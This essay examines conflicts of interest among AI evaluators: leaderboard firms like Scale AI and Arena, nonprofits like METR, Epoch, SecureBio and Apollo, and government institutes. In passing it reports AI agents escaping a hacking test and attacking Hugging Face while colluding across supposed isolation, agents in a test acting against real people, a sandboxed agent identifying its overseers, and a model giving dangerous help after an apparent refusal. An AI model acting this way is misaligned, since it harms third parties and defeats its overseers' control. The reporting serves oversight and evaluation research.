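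| Remote Labor Index | Paid remote work | Outside the top three | Opus 5.5, first (21.3) |

Muse models also do well elsewhere, though they are seldom first. Muse Spark 1.3 came third on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* ranked it fourth in October. Muse Spark 1.1 leads MCP Atlas by less than the margin of error, but it ranked sixth on Arena's text leaderboard, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. These tests measure different things, so a model can legitimately be first on one and sixth on another, but the clean sweeps on three of Scale's leaderboards still need some explanation.

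The legal leaderboard has the best documentation. Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* reports that 182 professionals wrote the 1,100 questions, 500 of them legal and 600 financial. Each question has a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer might gain 8 points for mentioning a filing deadline and lose 10 for advising the client to ignore a court order. An OpenAI model, o4-mini, checks each answer against the rubric, and Scale converts the total to a score between 0 and 1, which the leaderboard shows as a percentage. The model agreed with human experts on 80.2% of judgements, about as often as two experts agreed with each other (79.6%).

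Scale clearly didn't design this test to flatter Meta. Meta already owned part of Scale when the test was published in November 2025, yet OpenAI's models took the top three places on the hard questions in both subjects. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is last of the 39 models on the legal leaderboard. Meta's first Muse model came out in April 2026, five months after the test.

It is more plausible that Meta has trained its models for this kind of test. *Professional Reasoning Bench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) links to pages on GitHub and Hugging Face, where researchers share code and data, so any developer could train its models on whatever is there. Meta may have an extra advantage if it also buys training examples from the same experts. Scale doesn't disclose on the leaderboard whether any of the 182 experts also work on data for Meta.

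The scores are also odd. On the legal questions, OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 48.6, and the far more capable GPT-6 Astra, which came 17 months later, scored 48.4. The test hardly measures whatever OpenAI improved between them. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 13 points higher than both. A model could get such a lead by learning to cover every item a rubric might contain, without being better at legal work. That would be legitimate training, but a law firm choosing a model would want to know about it.

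DistressBench worries me more. Meta's models take the top three places, and the third is called muse-glimmer-30b, which suggests that it's quite small. Crisis support is also a sensitive subject for Meta. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI companion chatbots in 2025 and sent questions to Meta, among others. A first place for crisis support is therefore useful to Meta, which half owns the firm that awarded it.

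Neither the front page nor the legal leaderboard mentions Meta's stake. Scale also doesn't appear to have published rules separating leaderboard staff from Meta and from the people who sell to it. Meta's stake carries no voting rights, which gives some protection because Meta can't outvote other shareholders. But Scale's staff still know that Meta owns 49% of the company. Readers of the leaderboard should know this too, and one sentence above each ranking would be enough to tell them.

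### Does the customer get a better grade?

Before Meta's deal, Bansal and Maini raised two objections to companies that both supply training data and run leaderboards. One is that a vendor has a financial reason to design tests around the strengths of the developers who buy its data. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* offers no evidence of this beyond the fact that Scale ranks some of its own customers, and it gives no example of a test that Scale skewed.

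Scale had an incentive to favour its customers, but it was probably weaker in 2024 than it sounds. Google, Meta and OpenAI were all customers, so a test that favoured one of them would have annoyed the others. The developers most likely to lose out were those that bought nothing from Scale. The balance among customers ended when Meta bought a stake in Scale and OpenAI stopped being a customer.

A conflict of interest also makes honest results hard to believe. In September 2025 Scale AI launched SEAL Showdown, which ranks models by the votes of unpaid users in more than 100 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Two months later Scale reported that these users ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 significantly lower than other models, and examined whether the settings or the type of task explained the low ranking. The finding may be sound,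 but it came from a company part-owned by OpenAI's rival, a few months after OpenAI stopped buying from it.

Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" and build internal walls like those regulators require in banks. The statement is the easier remedy, and it would have revealed that OpenAI commissioned work from Epoch AI. A wall can keep test questions away from the people who make training data, but both teams still depend on the same company's profits.

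Scale doesn't seem to have answered these objections directly. The closest it came in its 2024 announcement was to complain that community-based rankings lack rigorous checks of their evaluators' expertise. That is a fair complaint and a reason to let Scale write tests, but it doesn't justify keeping Scale's customer relationships off the page.

### When the same people teach and grade

Bansal and Maini's other objection applies even if everyone is honest. As in the invented Brightwell example, a model picks up the habits of the annotators who wrote its training data, such as short paragraphs or a cautious tone. If the same annotators later grade that model against a rival, they'll tend to prefer it, even without knowing which model is which.

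They tested this with language models in place of human annotators. GPT-4o answered 10,000 instructions for an imaginary vendor, Alpha, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the same instructions for another, Beta. The researchers trained model A on Alpha's answers and model B on Beta's, and had both models respond to 805 new queries. Then GPT-4o and Claude each picked the better response to every query.

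| Judge | Preferred model A (Alpha's data) | Preferred model B (Beta's data) | A's rating | B's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Alpha) | 407 | 396 | 1003 | 996 |
| Claude (Beta) | 314 | 489 | 959 | 1040 |

The ratings use Elo, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into points. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* emphasises that A's rating differs by 44 points between the judges. But B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the gap between them changes by 88 points, from A leading by 7 with its own vendor's judge to A trailing by 81 with the other vendor's.

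GPT-4o gave A 93 more verdicts than Claude did, which is clearly more than chance would explain. The experiment reports a self-bias of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both figures come from those same 93 verdicts, divided by different totals, so they don't show that both judges are biased. If B was the better model and deserved 61% of the wins, Claude judged fairly and all the bias was GPT-4o's. If the models were equally good, nearly all of it was Claude's. Telling these cases apart would require a third judge with no link to either vendor.

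It's also hard to know how much of this carries over to answers written by people, but two differences suggest a smaller effect in practice. A language model writes all 10,000 answers in a single style, while hundreds of contractors write in many, although a vendor's written guidelines will push them towards one. Models A and B also each learned from one vendor's answers, whereas OpenAI said that Scale supplied only a small fraction of its data.

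The effect should also depend on the kind of question. An annotator's taste matters a lot for crisis support or legal advice, where experts choose what goes into the rubric, but it can't change the answer to a sum. The vendor could test for this effect on a given leaderboard by having a second group of experts, who have never worked for it, write rubrics for 100 of the same questions, and then publishing both rankings. This would cost little for a company of Scale's size.

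### Twenty-seven private variants

Chatbot Arena, now just Arena, gets its questions and its verdicts from the public. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings, such that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A lead of 17 points means A should win about 52% of the time, and a lead of 100 points means 64%. The formula assumes that each rating comes from a fair sample of a model's contests.

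Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules broke that assumption. They combined records of about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025. This sample included 27 private variants from Meta, tested shortly before Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. Arena's separate image leaderboard had 16 more from Meta.

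When a developer publishes only its best variant, part of the score is due to luck, as with the ten model versions in the FrontierMath example. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling Arena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

When a model takes part in a contest through its developer's servers, the developer receives the visitor's question, which helps it predict what future visitors will ask. "The Leaderboard Illusion" also estimates that OpenAI received about 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The shares differed partly because Arena showed some models far more often than others. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of contests, compared with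 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Arena had also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but officially listed only 47 as retired.

In a training experiment, raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The study's widely quoted 112% gain is this relative increase. The same data gave limited benefits on other tasks.

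The researchers had an interest of their own, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses. Most of them worked for Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranks, and they began the study because they thought Arena was showing one of those models too rarely. A later abstract, for the NeurIPS conference, no longer names Meta and refers to "one provider" whose published model ranked second.

### Arena's answer

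Arena replied that every developer could submit as many variants as it had capacity for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the charge of favouritism. But in the same reply Arena promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, so a small developer reading the old policy may well not have known this was allowed.

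Arena's and the study's figures for open models' share of the data are closer than they seem. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put the true number at 40.9%. The study's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding its 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's count.

Arena had a stronger case about the size of the advantage. The study's simulation depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed, and its results are inconsistent. In one passage, 10 variants add about 100 points, and in another, 20 variants add about 50. Arena calculated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points, and that this gain would fade as new votes came in. Cohere's two identical entries had fewer votes and a margin of error of about 21 points. At that margin, the best of 27 identical models would score a little over 20 points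 too high on average.

Arena's answer to the experiment with identical models was weaker. It pointed out that the two scores were within each other's margin of error, which is expected when the models are the same. But a developer that publishes the best of 27 scores is taking advantage of that margin.

Arena also argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. I agree that a variant that wins more votes is better at pleasing voters, but whether it's better for anything else depends on what those voters like. Llama 4 weakens Arena's argument. According to a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Meta had entered a version customised to appeal to human voters without making this clear enough, and Arena had to add the version that Meta actually released. Willison also objected that Arena was hiding the scores of all the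 rejected variants, because those scores would have helped outsiders judge how well a developer was doing.

Arena has since tightened some of its rules. Under a policy last updated on 30 April 2026, a developer that wants a published score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Arena treats a pre-release score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. But Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several variants and get the results privately. Arena hasn't adopted the study's main recommendation, which was to publish every score permanently.

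### What Arena sells now

Arena became a company in April 2025 and began charging developers that September. Its AI Evaluations service reports how a model does with Arena's users and includes samples of their feedback (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Annualised revenue reached $30 million in December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

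Customers pay Arena by usage. In 2025 Singh and colleagues asked for a strict limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time. Such a limit could now cost Arena money, because developers that test more variants presumably buy more evaluation. Selling feedback samples also widens the data gap between rich and poor developers, though small developers can now buy some.

In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, thanks users for helping to sustain "a free and independent platform". The platform is free to users, but its independence now rests mainly on its need to keep the public's trust, since developers would pay less for a leaderboard that nobody believed. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* makes this case, and notes that Arena ran its more than 300 pre-release tests on the same system as its public ones. I find that moderately reassuring, but Arena's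 concern for its reputation guards against scandals better than against small favours, and Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as the companies that sell training data.

### Other companies with something to sell

Mercor, which finds experts to write training data, earns more than $1 billion a year, and Surge is in the same business. Both also publish benchmarks, which Sacra describes as a way to sell research, data and evaluation products. Scale was in the same position before Meta took a stake in it, and the same annotator problem applies if the same experts work on both the training data and the benchmarks.

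Design Arena, which lets users compare models' designs, depends on fewer customers. Sacra estimates its annualised revenue at $60 million in July 2026, most of it from a small number of large contracts. Developers pay it for private evaluations, data on users' preferences, and benchmarking on the day a model comes out. With so few large customers, Design Arena would find it hard to ignore one that threatened to leave over a bad ranking.

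Mpathic ranks chatbots on how they handle people at risk, using long conversations with trained psychologists. Axios reported that leading developers also pay Mpathic to improve how their models behave in such conversations. Any publication of the ranking should disclose these payments. A developer that hired Mpathic could learn what Mpathic's clinicians look for without seeing a test conversation.

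Vals AI advertises "Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks". It runs all its own tests and creates many of them in-house, on subjects that include cybersecurity and mental health. Its site also has sections for a product called Vals Smith and for government work. The slogan would be more credible if the site also listed the developers that pay Vals AI and what they buy.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the company's methods in detail, including its grading prompts, which makes its scoring easier to check than Scale's. But its Intelligence Index combines its own tests with other people's, and this can bring in somebody else's conflict of interest. One of the index's nine tests is HLE-Diamond, a version of Humanity's Last Exam, which Scale created with the Center for AI Safety. A buyer who uses the index to avoid rankings by Scale, which Meta part-owns, would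 therefore still rely partly on questions that Scale helped to write. Meta's models have not visibly benefited from this. When Muse Spark 1.2 replaced 1.1, its score on the original exam fell from 45% to 44%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

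## Nonprofit evaluators and the sources of their money

Nonprofit evaluators have no shareholders, and few have sales as large as those of Scale AI or Arena. But they still need money to pay their staff, and they can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 survey, covers 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers report a new model's tests and safeguards. It links every evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation behind it, and each organisation to its funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, meaning that developers had tested their own models. The other 166 or so were outside evaluations, about two per system card.

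The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some of them get money from developers whose models they help to test. A small set of foundations, companies and governments provides more of the funding than it would if funding were allocated at random. Some concentration is to be expected, since *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a field with only a small number of specialised private evaluators, and a donor who worries about AI will naturally support several of them. The comparison with chance doesn't show whether an evaluator could survive losing its biggest funder, which matters more.

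The survey can count only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose, as its researchers acknowledge. Epoch AI lists donations of $70,000 or more and may omit contracts worth less than $30,000. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, sorts information about its funding and its relationships with developers into six levels of confidentiality (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026), so some of that information presumably stays private. The survey is much more likely to miss a tie than to include a false one, so its count of evaluators with developer money is best read as a minimum.

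### What four evaluators hold and who pays them

METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research and Epoch AI all publish some of their rules on money.

| Evaluator | Legal form | What it keeps private | Payment from developers | Main rule on conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Software and research tasks; developers' confidential information | None, but large amounts of free model use | No money from AI companies or frontier developers' employees |
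| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Several biology tests, with held-out portions | Costs of some assessments; licences for its tests | No payment that depends on results |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Most new projects, at least at first | Fees at market rates | No payment that depends on results; no other grants or investment from companies it tests |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | FrontierMath | Fees for commissioned work | Editorial independence; disclosure of sponsors and data access |

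METR has the strictest funding rule, which bans gifts from developers' employees. The ban is fairly new. METR's founder, Barnes, earlier wrote in *Quick takes* that METR was open to such gifts if they came from people below the senior ranks and made up less than half of its funding. The ban was sensible, since an employee with shares in a developer gains from good test results much as the company does. METR's donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and several individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also gets money from the AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office.

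METR still accepts free use of developers' models. It estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that it used about $400,000 worth of credits in a single investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Credits are less tempting than cash because METR can't pay salaries with them, but without them it would have to raise the money elsewhere or run fewer experiments.

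*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio licenses its tests to several leading developers. SecureBio also has a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, several grants from the Frontier Model Forum, and contracts with CAISI and the EU AI Office. Its work for the EU AI Office runs for three years, and it plans to build its Virology Capabilities Test into the European Commission's assessments.

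That test is less private than SecureBio's others. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain the dataset. SecureBio describes three other tests as non-public: the World Class Bio benchmark, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. When SecureBio runs a private test for a developer, it withholds the answers and reports only overall scores, so the developer can't tell which items its model got wrong. SecureBio forbids developers to train on any of its tests.

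SecureBio also helps build the safeguards. It has given developers training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which they used to filter what their models are trained on. This work is probably useful, but it creates a milder version of the problem at Scale, where the same people may both train and test models. If the experts who draw up the list also write the test, the filter will work best on the topics in the test. The model will then score low, which will make both SecureBio and the developer look good, but it may still contain knowledge of dangerous topics that neither the list nor the test covers. A test written by a different group of virologists would show whether this happens.

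Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend, is no longer a nonprofit. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Apollo Research (2026) announced a venture capital round led by 50Y and said that philanthropy would continue to support its governance work and some of its research. One of its three board seats is for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first, but the other two directors can outvote that person.

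Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that the company generally asks for a fair market price because evaluators in a healthy industry should be properly paid. Anyone at Apollo with a financial interest in a developer stays out of that developer's evaluation. Apollo published these rules two months before it announced its product business. It now offers Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents, and its first target customers are companies at the forefront of building or using such agents. The rules forbid investment and unrelated grants from a company that Apollo tests, but they don't mention product sales. A developer could therefore buy Watcher and then have Apollo test its next model.

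Epoch AI relies heavily on one donor, Coefficient Giving. Epoch's *Our funding* lists gifts from Coefficient Giving totalling $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. This is about 96% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Epoch also earns money from commissioned work but gives no figures for it. Besides its work for OpenAI, it ran model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025 and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024. It tries to charge at least what industry consultants would, so that donors don't subsidise AI companies.

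Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It argues that these will gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most, which makes sense as a financial hedge. Still, they are an odd investment for the organization that holds FrontierMath, a test whose record scores make news. A single score is unlikely to move a diversified portfolio much, so the practical risk is small, but Epoch could remove it by choosing other shares.

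### Money

Evaluators need their funders to renew, and a few funding decisions can quickly change an evaluator's finances. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory that reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop may look worse than it was, because American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant entirely in the first year. But Redwood was spending its reserves, which gives an organisation a strong incentive to consider what its next funder wants to hear.

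Developer money can also reach an evaluator indirectly. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, gave SecureBio $17.2 million for an early warning system for disease outbreaks. SecureBio's *Building a three-day early warning* says that only its Detection division may spend the money and that the grant places no limits on what anybody at SecureBio may publish. That protects the AI division from direct pressure, though its staff still know that a harsh report on OpenAI might cost their colleagues a second grant. A rule like Apollo's against unrelated grants would probably have prevented this arrangement, at least if SecureBio treated the foundation and the company as one organisation.

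### Access

Access dependence is an evaluator's need for a developer's permission to test unreleased models or look inside the company. METR, which takes no money from developers, provides the clearest evidence of the effects of this dependence.

In February and March 2026, METR studied whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies provided their most capable internal models and confidential information about how they monitored them. The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

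METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses the concessions METR made to the companies. Any company could withdraw without the public finding out if it did so before approving its confidential information for publication. Companies could also redact that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that its need for good relationships made it slower to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

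Letting a company leave without public notice is more troubling than leaving out a claim that one can't defend, which is ordinary editing. There's no sign that a fifth company joined, saw a damaging private draft and left, but the published report would look the same if one had.

OpenAI had even more control over METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine, and it could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR writes that its decisions during drafting and redaction were affected by its awareness that a report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI also responded well to some criticism, inviting the team back twice after METR raised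 questions and noted gaps in the data in its private reports.

The law has done little to change this so far. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire an outside auditor of their choice every year to check whether they comply with the law's risk management requirements. This does not entitle METR or SecureBio to test any particular model.

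Some evaluators now want more access inside AI developers. Apollo Research argues, in September 2026 posts listed on *Our blog*, that testing only a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, and that evaluators need the same access as employees. Evaluators would learn more with that access, but they would also have more to lose if the developer ended the arrangement, and they would spend their days beside the people whose work they were judging.

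### Careers and shared circles

In 2025 several Epoch employees left to found Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. They included Tamay Besiroglu, who had apologised for the secrecy around FrontierMath. An evaluator's employee who plans such a business has a reason to stay on good terms with its future customers. The founders also had years of experience in judging which tasks are difficult for AI models, which is valuable to a developer even if nobody reveals any private test items. There's no evidence that any of them favoured a developer while at Epoch.

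People also move from evaluators to the companies they have tested. According to Longterm Wiki, a former co-leader of SecureBio's AI project went to Anthropic. Barnes moved the other way, working at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR. She has written that METR needs people who might otherwise work at a leading developer, so it has to compete with developers' salaries.

Evaluators probably can't avoid this entirely. The people best able to find flaws in a new model are often those who have helped build other models, and an evaluator that refused to hire them would do worse work. The pressure is also hard to measure, because it can affect people who break no rules. A researcher who hopes to join Anthropic in two years might describe a failure as "a limitation" without noticing that they had softened it. Recusal rules like Apollo's deal with shares and other financial interests, but they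 can't easily cover a job that somebody only hopes to get.

### Coefficient Giving and Anthropic

The strongest criticism of the philanthropic model comes from *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which argues that the main funder of AI safety work, Coefficient Giving, has close ties to Anthropic, one of the companies its grantees evaluate. Coefficient Giving was known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* calls it by far the biggest funder in the field.

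Epoch and SecureBio both name Coefficient Giving as a funder. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant from Coefficient Giving to SecureBio in March 2025 to study how a group of experts working together performed on the virology test. METR doesn't list Coefficient Giving among its named donors, but *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from it in 2022.

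Open Philanthropy's personal ties to Anthropic are through Holden Karnofsky, one of its co-founders. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. The paper says none of this is secret and reports finding no evidence that his job had influenced any grant.

This tie would distort a test result only if an evaluator expected its grantmakers to resent criticism of Anthropic because a founder of their organisation now works there. That is possible, but the influence would be indirect. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, not from Anthropic.

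Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a more direct link between evaluators and developers. He led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Epoch lists a $600,000 gift from Tallinn and $646,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he also backs. METR has received money on that fund's recommendation. METR bans gifts from developers' employees but not from developers' investors, although an investor may gain far more from a developer's success than a junior engineer would.

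Evaluators may also hope for money from Anthropic's seven founders, who all announced in January 2026 that they would give away 80% of their wealth. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates the pledge at up to $37.8 billion and calls this roughly seven times the $336 million that Coefficient Giving has distributed, but it is more than 110 times as much. The essay also describes the $336 million inconsistently, as spending on AI safety since 2017 in one place and on all causes since 2011 in another, so its figures need care. Even so, if the estimate of the pledge is roughly right, 1% of it would be $378 million.

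Anthropic's founders haven't named any recipients for the money they pledged. But an evaluator that hopes for a donation has an interest in the founders' goodwill and in Anthropic's share price, which determines how much they can give. Disclosure rules don't help much, because there is no payment to disclose yet. This makes the pledge a greater concern than Karnofsky's job.

Open Philanthropy tries to manage these ties through a conflict of interest policy. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy Summary* acknowledges that many of its staff have close personal links to organisations that benefit from its grants. It says these links give staff useful information but also create conflicts, which the policy is meant to handle openly and fairly. The policy may protect the choice of grantees, but it gives them no assurance that they can safely criticise Anthropic. Coefficient Giving has said publicly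 that the field needs more funders. Meanwhile, it has offered evaluation projects between $200,000 and $5 million each, according to Open Philanthropy. A single grant near the upper end could immediately make a small evaluator dependent on it.

METR sought money from outside the usual group of donors, while Epoch accepts that its funding is concentrated and relies on its right to publish what it believes. Epoch's position looks weaker, but few other sources could provide $47.8 million. Money from AI developers would create a worse conflict of interest, and government funding has its own difficulties.

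SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety practices, gets most of its money from Tallinn and has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board. Yet it has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which is some evidence against simple favouritism. Anthropic still ranks first, and outsiders can't tell from the scores alone whether it earned that place or the criteria happen to suit it.

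### Do evaluators profit from alarm?

An evaluator that exists because people fear AI might also overstate the danger. METR tells potential donors that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and a frightening result gives them a good reason to donate. Apollo now has a commercial interest as well, because it sells a tool for catching agents that misbehave. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to the US Senate about misaligned AI in 2026. He may be entirely right about the danger, but a witness whose company sells a product to address it should disclose that when testifying.

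The published results don't show a consistent lean towards alarm. In a randomised trial, METR found that experienced software developers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, and *Why donate?* lists this among METR's main achievements. A group that raised money purely on fear would have little reason to advertise that result. In a study of rogue deployments, METR concluded that AI agents could plausibly start small ones but couldn't make them very hard to stop. SecureBio found that AI agents could use protein design tools but were inconsistent on tasks with many steps.

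It's also often unclear whether a result helps or hurts a developer. A high score on a hacking test may frighten a donor and impress an investor, so capability scores are poor evidence for or against an evaluator's independence. Findings about failed safeguards or a developer's own conduct are better evidence, because no company wants to advertise them.

### Findings that developers didn't want

In spring 2026, SecureBio reported that on several of its tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then gave a closely related answer that would have been nearly as useful. OpenAI had paid the costs of the assessment, and the OpenAI Foundation was still deciding whether to give SecureBio a $17.2 million grant. The foundation made the grant despite the finding. This is good evidence that the funding didn't soften this one report, but SecureBio might find it harder to be as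 blunt when the grant comes up for renewal and a whole division depends on it.

Epoch also produced a result unfavorable to a paying client, OpenAI. It scored o3 at 10%, whereas OpenAI had announced 25% for an earlier version of the model. OpenAI continued to work with Epoch afterwards.

METR's Hugging Face report is the most damaging of the three. According to the report, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR and Redwood published their 91-page account on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). As a result, OpenAI's version was never the only detailed one available. But METR's scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes, which would have reflected most directly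 on OpenAI's management.

An evaluator captured by its funders might give its paying clients' models higher scores than other testers do, soften its reports as a grant decision approaches, or stop publishing reports on one company. An outsider can check the scores if two evaluators run comparable tests, but needs a record of abandoned evaluations to interpret missing reports.

Continued access is harder to interpret. OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack only months after taking part in a study that found weaknesses in how developers control their agents. It may have chosen METR because METR is competent and fair, or because it expected METR to be polite.

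METR tentatively plans to repeat that study in late 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all appeared in the first report, so readers would notice if one of them were missing from the second, even if the rules let it withdraw quietly.

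## Government institutes and national interest

Government institutes don't have to win grants or customers, but each belongs to a government that wants its country to do well in AI. Two of the best known are CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). American developers let both institutes test models before release. Both also test Chinese models, many of which anyone can download.

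### What the two institutes hold

In May 2024 the British institute gave leading models more than 600 private, expert-written chemistry and biology questions. UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) reports that several models did about as well as people with PhD-level training. The institute called the five models it tested red, purple, green, blue and yellow, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). These code names kept readers from learning which company's model was best at answering questions about dangerous chemistry, and also protected the companies from being compared with each other.

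The institute also has more than 80 automated hacking tests and a collection of requests for help with crimes, according to UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*. It has since built simulated company networks for AI agents to attack.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July evaluation of a Chinese model, lists four of CAISI's own private tests. For PortBench, CAISI runs hidden test cases on each program the model translates, and the score is the percentage passed. HijackEval tests whether an agent in a simulated office obeys malicious instructions planted in its emails and documents. CAISI uses the other two, a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests and a set of sensitive biology questions, to measure how often a model refuses and how much detail it gives away.

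CAISI doesn't disclose how many tasks PortBench has, but it reports a standard error of 5.4 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro's score. With scores between 0 and 100, a standard error that large is possible only with about 85 tasks or fewer, so either PortBench is fairly small or CAISI tested DeepSeek on only part of it.

### Why dangerous questions suit a government

Public money is the simplest advantage. The British institute doesn't need a developer to like its report before it can pay its staff.

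Governments can also protect test questions with secrecy law. A nonprofit can sue an employee who leaks a question about nerve agents, but a state can classify the question and prosecute the leaker. The AI Security Institute uses code names for each main AI company and each test of an unreleased model, so that an overheard conversation reveals less.

Governments also have information that other custodians lack. A nonprofit that wants to test whether AI could help someone make a weapon has to guess which step amateurs usually fail at, while a defence laboratory may know from intelligence reports or its own experiments. The British institute works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies take part. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton wrote in a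 post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that companies can't run tests tied to national security on their own.

A test that relies on classified knowledge is the hardest to justify in public. UK AISI leaves its work on dangerous science out of its research agenda, so outside biologists can't object if it tests the wrong things.

Government systems are not automatically secure either. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises an April 2026 experiment in which the institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform. The agent still worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Later in the year, agents in a routine hacking test took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute disclosed this itself, tightened its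 security, and published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five subjects. Two of them, PortBench and the ARC Prize Foundation's semi-private puzzles, are not public.

| Benchmark | Subject | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
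| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Programming | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Programming | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
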